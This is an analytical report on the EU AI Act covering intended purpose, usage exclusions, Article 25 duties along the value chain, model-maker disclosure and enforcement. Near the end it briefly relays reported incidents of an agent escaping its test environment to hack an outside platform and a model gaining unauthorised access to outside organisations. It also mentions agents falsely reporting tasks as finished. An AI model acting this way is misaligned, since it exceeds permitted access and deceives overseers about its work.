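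Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, met on 16 November and discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its advice. Even the final text will not be binding, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from it, so a provider that classifies its agent differently will need to document its reasons.

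### Comparing usage policies with advertising

In January 2025, well before the draft, *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their regulatory exposure. But according to DLA Piper, many general-purpose providers promote a wide range of uses and refer explicitly to human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch on areas in Annex III. When a provider does both, paragraph 12 disregards the exclusion.

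The three answers give different results for different combinations of policy and advertising. The four providers in the table are hypothetical.

| What the provider's materials say | If the provider's description decides | If foreseeable use decides | Under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For any office task", with no exclusions | Arguably not high-risk, because no listed use appears | High-risk | High-risk |
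| Hiring excluded in the terms, but shown in the advertising | High-risk, because advertising is part of the description | High-risk | High-risk |
| "For office work", with every Annex III use excluded in all materials | Not high-risk | High-risk, because the agent can still rank applicants | Probably not high-risk |
| "For matching invoices", stated everywhere | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk, if the agent can do little else | Not high-risk |

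The choice of answer matters most for the agents in the first and third rows. They could be identical, including their model and tools, but under the draft one would carry the Act's heaviest duties and the other almost none, only because of the wording around them.

Real materials will seldom be as clear-cut as those in the table. The CMS guide, which Microsoft promotes, gives the example of a recruiter who has Copilot translate or summarise CVs. Under paragraph 12, an authority could ask whether Microsoft, by promoting the guide, presents Copilot as a tool for recruitment. Microsoft could answer that a law firm wrote the guide, that it explains legal roles and does not advertise a feature, and that translating a CV is at most preparatory. Those are good answers, but summarising is less clearly preparatory than translating, because a summary that leaves out a qualification can influence who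 gets an interview.

Advertising is also hard to keep consistent, because a large provider's usage policy may come from its lawyers, its product page from its marketing department and its customer stories from sales teams in different countries. One customer story about faster hiring could undermine an exclusion that the rest of the company respects. Paragraph 12 does not specify whether a single lapse is enough to defeat the exclusion. It requires coherence "across all materials", which suggests a strict approach, but it also refers to the "overall presentation", which leaves room for tolerance.

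### What exclusion does to the duty to inform

A provider that excludes no uses would have to give instructions for every use in Annex III. For a general office agent, it would have to state the expected accuracy for scoring exams, assessing creditworthiness, evaluating evidence in criminal cases and examining asylum applications, among other uses. It would also need to know how the agent performs for the people each use affects. No provider could do this well for all eight areas in Annex III, and few would try, so the rule gives providers a strong reason to exclude these uses.

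An agent that is excluded from the high-risk class needs no instructions for use under Article 13, not even the warnings about foreseeable misuse. To keep the agent out of that class, the provider has to tell customers not to use it for hiring, but does not have to tell them what would go wrong if they did.

A provider could also exclude every use listed in Annex III except one, such as recruitment, and then test the agent and write instructions for that use. The agent would then be high-risk, and its instructions would have to warn about foreseeable misuse in other fields, such as credit scoring. A customer may therefore learn more about the dangers of an excluded use from this provider than from one that supports no high-risk use.

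Bertuzzi predicted that intended purpose might drive "a new market dynamic". One plausible result is that companies will sell the same agent in several versions, a general one that excludes all listed uses and more expensive ones with documentation for hiring or lending. Customers in those fields would then get better information than they do now if they bought the version documented for their field. But they might buy the general one instead, since it would be cheaper and could probably rank applicants too.

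### The dispute over the rule

The case for the Commission's rule is that it stops providers from avoiding duties by not naming uses. If only named uses counted, the provider of the most general agent would have the fewest duties, while a small company that honestly described its product as a CV sorter would have all of them. The rule also holds providers to what they tell customers, since a company that invites customers to use its agent for anything has little reason to object when an authority includes hiring. And it relies on documents that an authority can read, so nobody has to guess what a provider privately intended.

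Even ACT, which prefers the stated purpose as the test, works with paragraph 12 rather than asking the Commission to drop it. It asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow system stays outside the high-risk class if its provider clearly limits the purpose across all materials, however capable the underlying model is. This reading follows almost directly from the text. ACT's members often build specialised products on other companies' models, so a rule that rewards a precise description suits them.

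The main opposition comes from larger software companies. Their association, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the draft guidelines turn the intended-purpose test into a "capability test". It says that a general-purpose system would be high-risk unless its provider prevented every foreseeable high-risk use, and that no provider can technically do this. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that other business groups are also concerned that the draft could place general-purpose AI in the high-risk class.

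This overstates paragraph 12, which calls for providers to limit or exclude uses in their materials, but not to make those uses impossible. The phrase about feasible and foreseeable uses comes after that condition and most naturally describes providers that have not met it. BSA wants the Commission to delete the phrase. The Commission would lose little by doing so and would remove an ambiguity, but the presumption against general-purpose providers would remain because it rests on the previous sentence.

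BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), its reply of 15 July, also argues that a customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use has changed the system's purpose and should be responsible for the result. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties. But the argument assumes that the customer has changed the purpose, which is the point in dispute. If the provider offered the agent for any task, an employer who uses it for hiring has not changed its purpose. The argument works only where the provider had excluded hiring, and in that case paragraph 12 already gives the provider most of what it wants.

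BSA makes a stronger point when it asks for examples of contract terms that would count as consistent limits. But its own proposal is too generous, because it would exempt any system that the provider clearly presents as "not specifically developed/designed" for particular high-risk uses. A provider could say that of every general-purpose agent without discouraging any customer from using it to rank applicants, which would reopen the escape by silence.

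The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, also replied to the consultation. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* summarises its concern that general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if their providers never intended it. The organisation wants the guidelines to specify when a deployer takes over a provider's responsibilities. It also criticises examples in the draft that seem to let human oversight remove a system from the high-risk class, because people may rely too heavily on what an AI tells them.

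Its first point leads to what is probably the rule's most serious weakness, which is that a provider can exclude a use on paper without preventing it. Suppose a provider forbids using its agent for hiring in its terms, usage policy and instructions, and removes every mention of recruiters from its website. This would probably satisfy paragraph 12. But an employee in personnel who has read none of these documents still gives the agent two hundred applications and gets back a list of ten names. She has no instructions for this use, even though the provider has met its obligations.

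It is hard to prevent both over-inclusion and paper exclusions. If the Commission makes exclusion easy, few harmless agents will end up in the high-risk class, but more companies will leave it by wording alone. Making exclusion hard would make BSA's complaint more accurate. The Commission could ease this conflict by looking at the product as well as its documents. For example, an agent that recognises a request to rank applicants could tell the employee, who needs to know, that its provider has excluded this use. Agents will miss some of these requests, so demanding complete prevention would be unreasonable. But the draft does not require even this notice, so a provider whose agent ranks the applicants without comment can still meet paragraph 12.

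## Who must explain a use that nobody listed in advance?

Suppose a firm buys a general-purpose office agent for all its staff. Months later, a manager with a vacancy gives the agent two hundred applications and asks for the ten best. The AI Act treats ranking applicants as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 somebody should be able to tell her how well the agent does it and what tends to go wrong. The Act normally makes this the provider's job. Article 25 can make the firm the provider instead, depending largely on what the vendor (the company that sold the agent) wrote about hiring.

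### How a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" in a way that makes it high-risk. This expressly includes general-purpose systems. The deployer then takes on all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, technical documentation and instructions for use. The vendor stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but remains the provider of the agent it sells to everyone else.

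Article 25(2) requires the vendor to help the new provider. The original Act already demanded close cooperation, and the 2026 amendments specified what this includes. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the vendor must, where relevant, supply:

- "technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance" with a provider's duties
- information about "known limitations and failure modes"
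- "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation"

The paragraph does not apply if the vendor has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The table shows the likely result for three vendors that sell the same agent.

| What the vendor wrote about hiring | Who is probably the provider | Who owes instructions to whom | What the firm can demand from the vendor |
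|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded it clearly in all materials | The firm, if the manager's request changed the agent's purpose | The firm, to its own staff | Nothing under Article 25(2) |
| Excluded it in the terms but advertised it | The vendor | The vendor, to the firm | Instructions that cover hiring |
| Offered the agent for any office task and never mentioned hiring | The vendor, under the Commission's draft guidelines | The vendor, to the firm | Instructions that cover hiring |

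### A clear exclusion

If the vendor tells customers in its terms, in its usage policy and on its website not to rank job applicants with the agent, the agent is probably not high-risk as sold, and the vendor owes no instructions under Article 13. It then matters whether the manager's request changed the agent's purpose.

Schnurr (2026) discusses similar cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported. In one case, a company uses a general-purpose system to build a recruiting tool that takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because it gives the system a new purpose, not because of any technical change. In another case, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and the personnel staff use it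 to summarise CVs or compare candidates but rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr finds it less clear that this company becomes a provider.

The manager's case falls between these two. She built nothing, but she had the software do the ranking. If purpose is what counts, her request should have the same effect as the recruiting tool, because in both cases the software picks the shortlist. But the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, which covers using a system "in a way that is not in accordance with its intended purpose", supports the opposite view. Under that definition, a customer can evidently depart from a system's purpose without giving it a new one.

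A sensible rule would distinguish a single request from a regular practice. If the manager tries the ranking once, that looks like misuse, but if she saves the prompt and her department runs it for every vacancy, the firm has given the agent a new purpose. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, which would fit badly with an Act that is supposed to match duties to risks.

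On either view, the vendor doesn't have to explain the ranking to the manager. If her request was only misuse, the agent stays outside the high-risk class and nobody has to give her instructions. If the firm has become the provider, it has to write the instructions for its own staff. But the vendor or the maker of the underlying model has much of the information the firm needs to write them, such as facts about the training data, and the exclusion means the vendor doesn't have to share any of it.

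The exclusion therefore benefits the vendor by keeping the agent out of the high-risk class and by removing the vendor's duty to assist a customer who uses the agent for a high-risk purpose anyway. That customer takes on a provider's duties for a use the vendor may never have tested, but has no right under Article 25(2) to the vendor's documents.

There is a reasonable case for the exception. A vendor whose terms rule out using its agent for hiring shouldn't have to give its documentation to everyone who ignores those terms. A firm that cannot get the documentation cannot meet a provider's duties, so it should stop using the agent for hiring, as the vendor asked.

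But this works only if the firm knows it has become a provider. A manager who has not read the terms may not realize that she has made her employer one, and the vendor may not know either. Schnurr points out that the Act does not seem to require the new provider to notify the original one, and that a vendor with many customers may be unable to monitor them all.

The case for the exception is also weaker for known limitations than for technical documentation or testing access. Documentation can contain trade secrets, and giving customers access for testing costs money. But a vendor that already knows its agent sometimes skips scanned documents can tell customers at almost no cost. Lawmakers could have kept the duty to disclose known limitations and dropped the other two.

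### An exclusion that the advertising contradicts

Now suppose that the vendor's terms forbid using the agent for hiring, but its website shows a manager using it to shortlist applicants. The draft guidelines disregard such an exclusion, so the agent was already high-risk when the vendor sold it. The vendor is the provider and the firm is a deployer. The firm's manager has used the agent as advertised, and the vendor owes the firm instructions that cover ranking applicants.

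If a firm uses a general-purpose agent for hiring, the vendor will probably not have written an explanation of that use. The vendor may point to its terms and argue that the firm changed the agent's purpose. The firm can reply that hiring was already part of the purpose, because the vendor advertised it and sales material counts towards the purpose. Even if the firm lost and became the provider, it could still ask the vendor for help under Article 25(2) of the EU AI Act, since a vendor that advertises a use has hardly "clearly specified" that customers must avoid it.

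The firm has a good claim to information whether it is a deployer or the new provider, but it is much better off as a deployer, because the vendor would then have to test the agent for use in hiring and report the results. As the new provider, the firm would receive documents and access but would have to do the testing itself.

The vendor might still argue that a plain sentence in a signed contract is clear, whatever the website shows. Article 25(2) does not specify where the exclusion must appear. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, wants the Commission to clarify this and whether a vendor must back up its exclusion with technical safeguards. Schnurr also argues that a supplier with a contract concerning a high-risk system should not escape the related duty in Article 25(4) through a disclaimer if its own marketing promoted the high-risk use.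 The same reasoning fits Article 25(2). Otherwise a vendor could attract customers by advertising a use and then refuse to help them because its terms prohibited it.

### No mention of hiring

Under the draft guidelines, a vendor that offers its agent for "any office task" and never mentions hiring is also the provider, because the guidelines treat a purpose this broad as including the high-risk uses. But they do not bind courts, and a court could decide that hiring counts as an intended use only if the vendor's materials mention it. Under that ruling, the agent was not high-risk when the firm bought it.

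The firm might not be the provider either, because ranking applicants is an office task and the manager arguably stayed within the stated purpose. No company would then be the provider of a high-risk system. Two hundred applicants would depend on a ranking that no company had to test or explain, although both companies had kept to the vendor's description.

A court could avoid this by holding that the firm changed a vague purpose by making it specific. The firm would become the provider, but with full rights under Article 25(2), because this vendor never excluded anything. The firm could then demand more from a vendor that gave no thought to hiring than from one that carefully ruled it out.

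Those rights may be less useful than they appear. A vendor has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, and if it never considered that its agent might be used for hiring, it may not know how the agent treats career gaps. The text also doesn't clearly require the vendor to run new tests. Access for testing may be the most useful of these rights. A large employer could run the agent on several thousand old applications and compare its shortlists with those of its recruiters, but a firm with thirty employees and one vacancy has too few applications to learn much this way.

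### Information from other suppliers

A firm that becomes the provider despite a clear exclusion might rely on Article 25(4). It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tool or service it uses in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but Article 25(4) makes no exception for suppliers that have excluded high-risk uses.

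Schnurr considers it unclear whether a vendor that Article 25(2) releases can still have duties under Article 25(4). He thinks these duties should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the new provider about the high-risk system, and that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. He worries that rules for high-risk systems could otherwise spread to ordinary digital services. For example, an agent may call a search engine, and the search company cannot know that it is contributing to a hiring decision.

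This is convincing for the search engine but less so for the vendor, whose agent does the ranking. Schnurr's proposal would also remove the firm's last way to get the vendor's information under Article 25, and it has no clear basis in the text. When lawmakers amended Article 25 in 2026, they left paragraph 4 without an exception like the one in paragraph 2. However, paragraph 4 fits a recruiting tool that somebody built on top of the agent better than it fits an agent that the firm uses unmodified.

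Even a willing vendor may lack some of the information the firm needs, because its agent might run on another company's model and pass parts of the work to specialised agents from other suppliers. The firm could ask each of these companies directly, but it may not know who they are. Schnurr therefore prefers a chain, in which the firm asks the vendor and the vendor asks its own suppliers. Article 25(4) largely does not cover requests further up the chain, so these would depend on what each company had agreed with the next.

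### The deployer's own duties

The vendor lacks information too. It may know that the agent gets less reliable as tasks get longer, but only the firm knows what the job requires, which folders the agent can open and whether anyone checks the list before the rejections go out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that companies further up the chain therefore cannot complete the risk management for an agent, which somebody has to keep refining while the agent is in use. They also argue that duties based on provider disclosure do not deal adequately with responsibility spread across many companies.

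If they are right, the Act's duties for deployers look light, because the deployer has the most control over an agent once it is running. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it follows the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
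- ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the system at the workplace

Under the first of these duties, in Article 26(1), a memo to staff is probably not enough if the instructions prohibit the agent from rejecting anyone without a person's approval. The firm would have to switch on the approval step or remove the agent's permission to send email.

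But Article 26(1) only requires the firm to follow the instructions. If they cover office work in general, the firm could follow them fully while giving the agent every personnel file and letting it send rejections unsupervised. Article 26 does not separately require a deployer to limit an agent's tools, permissions or budget. The criticism holds for these choices, which are the ones a deployer controls most directly.

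This argument is less persuasive for supervision. A deployer must appoint competent people to supervise the system, however poor the instructions are. It must also suspend the system and alert the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It cannot rely on the instructions alone to judge that risk.

Article 27 comes closer to using what the deployer knows. It requires some deployers to assess, before first use, which groups a system is likely to affect in their setting and how it could harm them. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses high-risk systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that ranks applicants does not have to make this assessment, although data protection law may require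 a similar one.

These duties apply only if the system is high-risk. A firm that ignores a clear exclusion does not breach Article 26(1), because the agent it bought was not high-risk. The firm has almost no duties under the Act for the ranking if the manager's request counts as misuse, but it has all the duties of a provider if the request counts as a change of purpose. The Act sets no intermediate duties for a company that did not build the agent but decides what it may do.

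The firm would be in a better position if it bought an agent with instructions for hiring, even if it later went beyond them. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk system for screening applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the new provider under Article 25(1)(b). The retailer could still demand the vendor's help, because the exception in Article 25(2) applies to turning a system into a high-risk one, and this system was already high-risk.

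### When the agent reaches the task by itself

So far the manager has asked for a ranking. Suppose she instead asks the agent to arrange next week's interviews. It finds 200 applications and ten free slots, so it reads the applications, picks ten people and invites them. She sees a full calendar and may not realise that the agent has also turned down 190 applicants.

Article 25(1)(c) is hard to apply here because it requires someone to have changed the agent's purpose, and the manager asked only for scheduling. The agent cannot be responsible, because the rule applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and an agent is none of these. Schnurr concludes that the provision is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. He asks the Commission to clarify how to divide responsibility between the provider of such an agent and the organisation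 that runs it.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Commission's draft rule on combined systems extends to agents' linked actions, which could include the agent's reading, selecting and inviting. This solves only part of the problem, because the draft refers to an intended purpose. Under the draft, hiring counts as intended if the vendor offered the agent for any office task, regardless of how the agent came to do it, but if the vendor clearly excluded hiring, nobody intended that use.

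One solution would be to hold the firm responsible. It gave the agent far more applicants than slots, so the manager could have foreseen that the agent would have to choose between them. This is fair in her case, but it would be harsher on an employee who asked the agent to tidy a shared inbox that happened to contain a few applications.

The duty to explain could instead fall on the vendor, since it designed an agent that moves from scheduling to selecting without anyone's approval. But if the vendor were always responsible, clearly excluding a use would no longer protect it once the agent carried out that use anyway.

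It would also help here if the agent paused before choosing between applicants to notify the manager that the vendor has excluded hiring. If the manager then told it to continue, that would be the deliberate choice that Article 25(1)(c) assumes, and the firm could fairly be held responsible for it. A vendor that had not taken reasonable care to build in such a pause would have a weaker case for relying on its exclusion.

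### The promised guidelines on Article 25

The European Commission has promised to explain how Article 25 works. In December 2025 it announced that its AI Office would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In a footnote to its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission confirmed that it was preparing a separate text on Article 25, with more detail on when a customer becomes a provider. By early December 2026 it had not published a draft or final version of that text.

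For now, a firm's best protection is its contract. Before buying an office agent, the firm can ask the vendor to state in writing whether it excludes use in hiring, and to disclose the agent's known limitations either way. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for agreements between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. Such terms would most help small firms, which usually have to accept the vendor's contract.

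## What must the maker of the underlying model disclose in the EU?

A vendor that builds an office agent on another company's model can explain the agent only as well as it understands the model. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required the model's maker to give the vendor information about the model, regardless of how customers later use the agent.

Article 53(1)(a) requires the maker to keep technical documentation for the authorities. Article 53(1)(b) requires it to share information about the model with companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This information must give them a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The Act does not define "good understanding", but two annexes set out the minimum that the maker must document.

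### What the annexes list

The European Union's *Annex XII* requires the model's maker to give downstream providers a description of "the tasks that the model is intended to perform" and of the kinds of AI system it can go into. The maker must also give them the acceptable use policy and explain how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. Most of the other items are technical, such as the format of inputs and outputs and the type and origin of the training data.

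Lawmakers therefore kept the idea of an intended use even for models. It causes less trouble for models than for agents, because the maker of a general-purpose model has the same duties whether it describes the intended use as "language tasks" or lists forty uses. A vendor's description of its agent can determine whether the agent is classed as high-risk.

The item on outside software comes closest to covering agents. A maker could use it to state that its model can call tools such as a browser or a calendar, but the wording does not clearly require the maker to say how often those calls go wrong.

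The documentation in Annex XI is for the AI Office and national authorities. It covers more of how the maker built the model, including its design choices, computing power and energy use. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it must also include the results of the model's evaluation. The annex's second part, which requires detailed evaluation results, applies only to models with systemic risk. These models match or exceed the most advanced models in capability and could therefore cause large-scale harm.

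Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and basic information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A vendor that builds on an exempt model can test the model freely, but the maker has no duty under Article 53(1)(b) to answer the vendor's questions.

### The Model Documentation Form

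Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which turns these duties into detailed commitments that companies can choose to sign. Its Transparency chapter is for all makers of general-purpose models. Signatories must document a fixed set of facts before they put a model on the market and update this documentation when the model changes. They must also keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release.

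The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists these facts and marks who may receive each one. Makers should give downstream providers the facts marked for them without waiting for a request. The authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests them, and only if the information is strictly necessary for the authorities' work. The table shows the fields that matter most to the vendor of an office agent.

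| Field | What the model's maker records | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | A link or copy, or a statement that none exists | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of AI system | Either the kinds the model can go into or the kinds it should not go into, in up to 300 words | Yes | Yes |
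| Technical means for integration | The tools, infrastructure or instructions needed to build the model into a system | No | Yes |
| Data curation | How it cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes |
| Scope of the data | Subject areas, regions and languages | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias | Any methods it used to address bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Training process | The main steps, and what the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | No |

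The Form's examples of intended uses include scheduling, customer support and a "variety of natural language tasks". A maker could complete the field correctly by copying these examples, but the vendor of an office agent would learn almost nothing from them. The Form also gives "autonomous systems" as an example of a kind of AI system, so a maker can use those two words to record that its model is suitable for agents.

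A list of prohibited uses would be more informative. If the maker prohibits use in hiring, the vendor knows before it writes any advertising that it should not offer its agent for ranking job applicants. But the maker can describe intended uses instead, or enter "N/A" if specifying either is incompatible with the model's licence.

The Form has no field for test results or known limitations. A vendor could receive every item meant for it and still not learn that the model tends to skip pages in long documents. A completed form may therefore not give the vendor the "good understanding" that Article 53(1)(b) requires.

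The choice of recipients also looks odd from the vendor's side. To sell its agent for use in hiring, the vendor would have to explain how the agent performs for particular groups of people. The fields on bias and on the languages and regions in the data would help, yet the Form reserves them for the authorities. The need to protect trade secrets probably explains some of this, but a maker could disclose which languages dominate its training data without revealing much to competitors.

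### Requests for more information

The code partly makes up for these omissions by letting downstream providers request additional information. Signatories must publish contact details for such requests and answer within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The AI Office sets the deadline for its own requests.

A downstream provider can request only what it needs to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system, and to meet its duties under the Act. The maker can still protect its trade secrets. Suppose the vendor of a hiring agent wants to know how often the model misreads scanned CVs. That limitation is relevant to the agent, so the maker should disclose any results it has. If the maker has never tested this, the code does not clearly require it to do so.

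The 14-day deadline is also a commitment under the code, and the Act does not set one. A vendor whose supplier has not signed the code has to rely on the general wording of Article 53 or on its contract.

### The Model Report

The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to makers of models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim version without delay.

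Several parts of the report concern use:

- how people have used the model and how the maker expects them to use it
- the maker's assumptions and uncertainties about how others will build the model into AI systems
- the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything)
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
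- the foreseeable conditions under which the maker's justification would no longer hold

This suits agents much better than the Form does. The maker has to state its assumptions about use, so it can admit that it does not know every use in advance. For an agent, the samples can include "trajectories", which are records of the steps it took. An evaluator could use these to check whether the agent completed a task in a way that nobody wanted.

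Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the testing behind the report must also bring out what models can do inside larger systems with tools, such as agents. The maker must update the report if access to additional tools materially changes the model's capabilities, or if people start to use the model in materially different ways. For its most capable models, it must usually send an update at least every six months.

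But the report is about large-scale harm. Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Makers must also consider other possible systemic risks, and the code lists non-discrimination as an example. A maker could therefore examine whether its model would disadvantage certain applicants across the labour market, but it is less likely to examine how well an agent shortlists ten people for one vacancy.

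The vendor and its customers do not receive the full report. Signatories publish a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The maker does not have to publish one if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already met the code's criteria. Many makers also publish system cards, which are longer and cover more than the code requires.

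Independent evaluators may provide the public with more detail. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules when they publish their findings. A maker can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators also look for systemic risks, but their findings about a model's use of tools could help any company that builds an agent on that model.

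### Learning from actual use

A model maker cannot list every use of its model before release, but it can observe many of them afterwards. The code requires makers of models with systemic risk to monitor those models once they are on the market. It suggests collecting users' feedback, recording breaches of the use restrictions and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, among other methods. A maker that also sells its own agent must monitor the model as part of that agent.

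*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office explained this duty to signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026. The Office told them that analysing how people use a model can form part of this monitoring. Information about the model's use and its behaviour during use complements the tests done before release and feeds into several stages of the risk assessment.

This offers a way to deal with the problem of unlisted uses. If a model maker finds that thousands of offices use agents to rank job applicants, it could test how the model ranks them and warn the vendors whose agents run on the model.

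The monitoring duty does not require the maker to do either, because its purpose is to assess systemic risk and its results go to the AI Office. The maker may see the requests that reach its own servers, but it cannot directly observe a model that a customer has downloaded. Even when it can see a ranking, it usually cannot see what the employer did with it.

### Signatories and enforcement

Most of the relevant makers of the most advanced models have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. The AI Office has said it will regard signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not implement every commitment immediately. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means and report their measures to the Office, according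 to the Commission's answers to general questions.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe this benefit as a presumption that signatories comply. But according to the code itself, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A maker that has completed every field of the Form could therefore still face the objection that its customers do not understand the model well enough.

The AI Office has been able to raise such objections with legal force since 2 August 2026. Among other things, it can demand documents, obtain access to models and require makers to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

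The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not initially name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission had not written to some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

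Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

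Commissioner Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The last suggests that the AI Office takes its July explanation seriously. But all three mainly concern systemic risk, while the vendor of an office agent has the more ordinary concern of whether its supplier has told it enough to write honest instructions.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated channel through which downstream providers can now report alleged infringements by model makers. The AI Office treats these reports as confidential, which should help a provider that depends on the company it is reporting. However, the Office will need staff to investigate them. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

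### Who is left without information

The Form provides for disclosure to the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, which it describes as those that "intend to integrate" the model into their AI systems. The firm that runs the finished agent is not included. For example, an employer that buys an office agent does not integrate the model into a system, so it has no right under Article 53 to information about the model.

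That may remain true even if the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system by using the agent for hiring, because the vendor would still be the company that built the model into the agent. The employer would probably have to get its information from the vendor, which must keep the model maker's disclosures confidential. The vendor could explain in its own words that the agent struggles with scanned documents, but it might not be free to hand over the test report.

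Many agents come directly from the company that made the model. That company then owes the information in Annex XII to itself, and can meet the duty by passing documents between departments. Customers see none of these documents unless another rule requires it.

An independent vendor is only slightly better placed. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a maker could state that its model performs well on a broad range of tasks, add a few general warnings and claim to have provided a "good understanding". They find that the Act gives downstream companies few procedures for demanding more detail. The code's 14-day deadline and the new reporting channel weaken this criticism somewhat. But the deadline helps only if the maker has signed the code. A vendor that uses the channel still has to persuade the AI Office that the answer it received was too vague, with no definition to measure it against.

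### Is general information all a maker can supply?

Model makers can reasonably reply that they cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after a vendor combines the model with particular tools and a customer uses the result. Gardhouse and colleagues accept this point. For example, a maker that promised its model would rank applicants fairly would be guessing. On this view, makers can truthfully supply only general information, and a duty to be more specific would lead them to invent figures.

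A model's maker can justifiably leave out expected accuracy on a particular task, such as hiring, but it can still give detailed general information. It can report which tools it gave the model during testing, how long the test tasks were and which errors kept recurring. A vendor could use these details to decide what to test in its own agent.

The reply also doesn't justify withholding what the maker has learned since release. If the maker's monitoring shows that agents built on the model often report a task as finished when a step has failed, it can tell every vendor without knowing what their customers do. A recital in the Transparency chapter supports this by stating that makers may need to consider technological developments so that their information stays useful to downstream providers. But the recital adds no commitment, so a maker that discloses only what the Form covers can reasonably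 claim to have followed the chapter until a vendor requests more.

The Commission could fix much of this by adding a field for known limitations and failure modes and marking it for disclosure to downstream providers. The amended Article 25(2) already requires some vendors to disclose this information to customers who turn an agent into a high-risk system. Those vendors can disclose only what they know, and they have to get much of that from the model's maker.

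## What do model cards and system cards tell a deployer?

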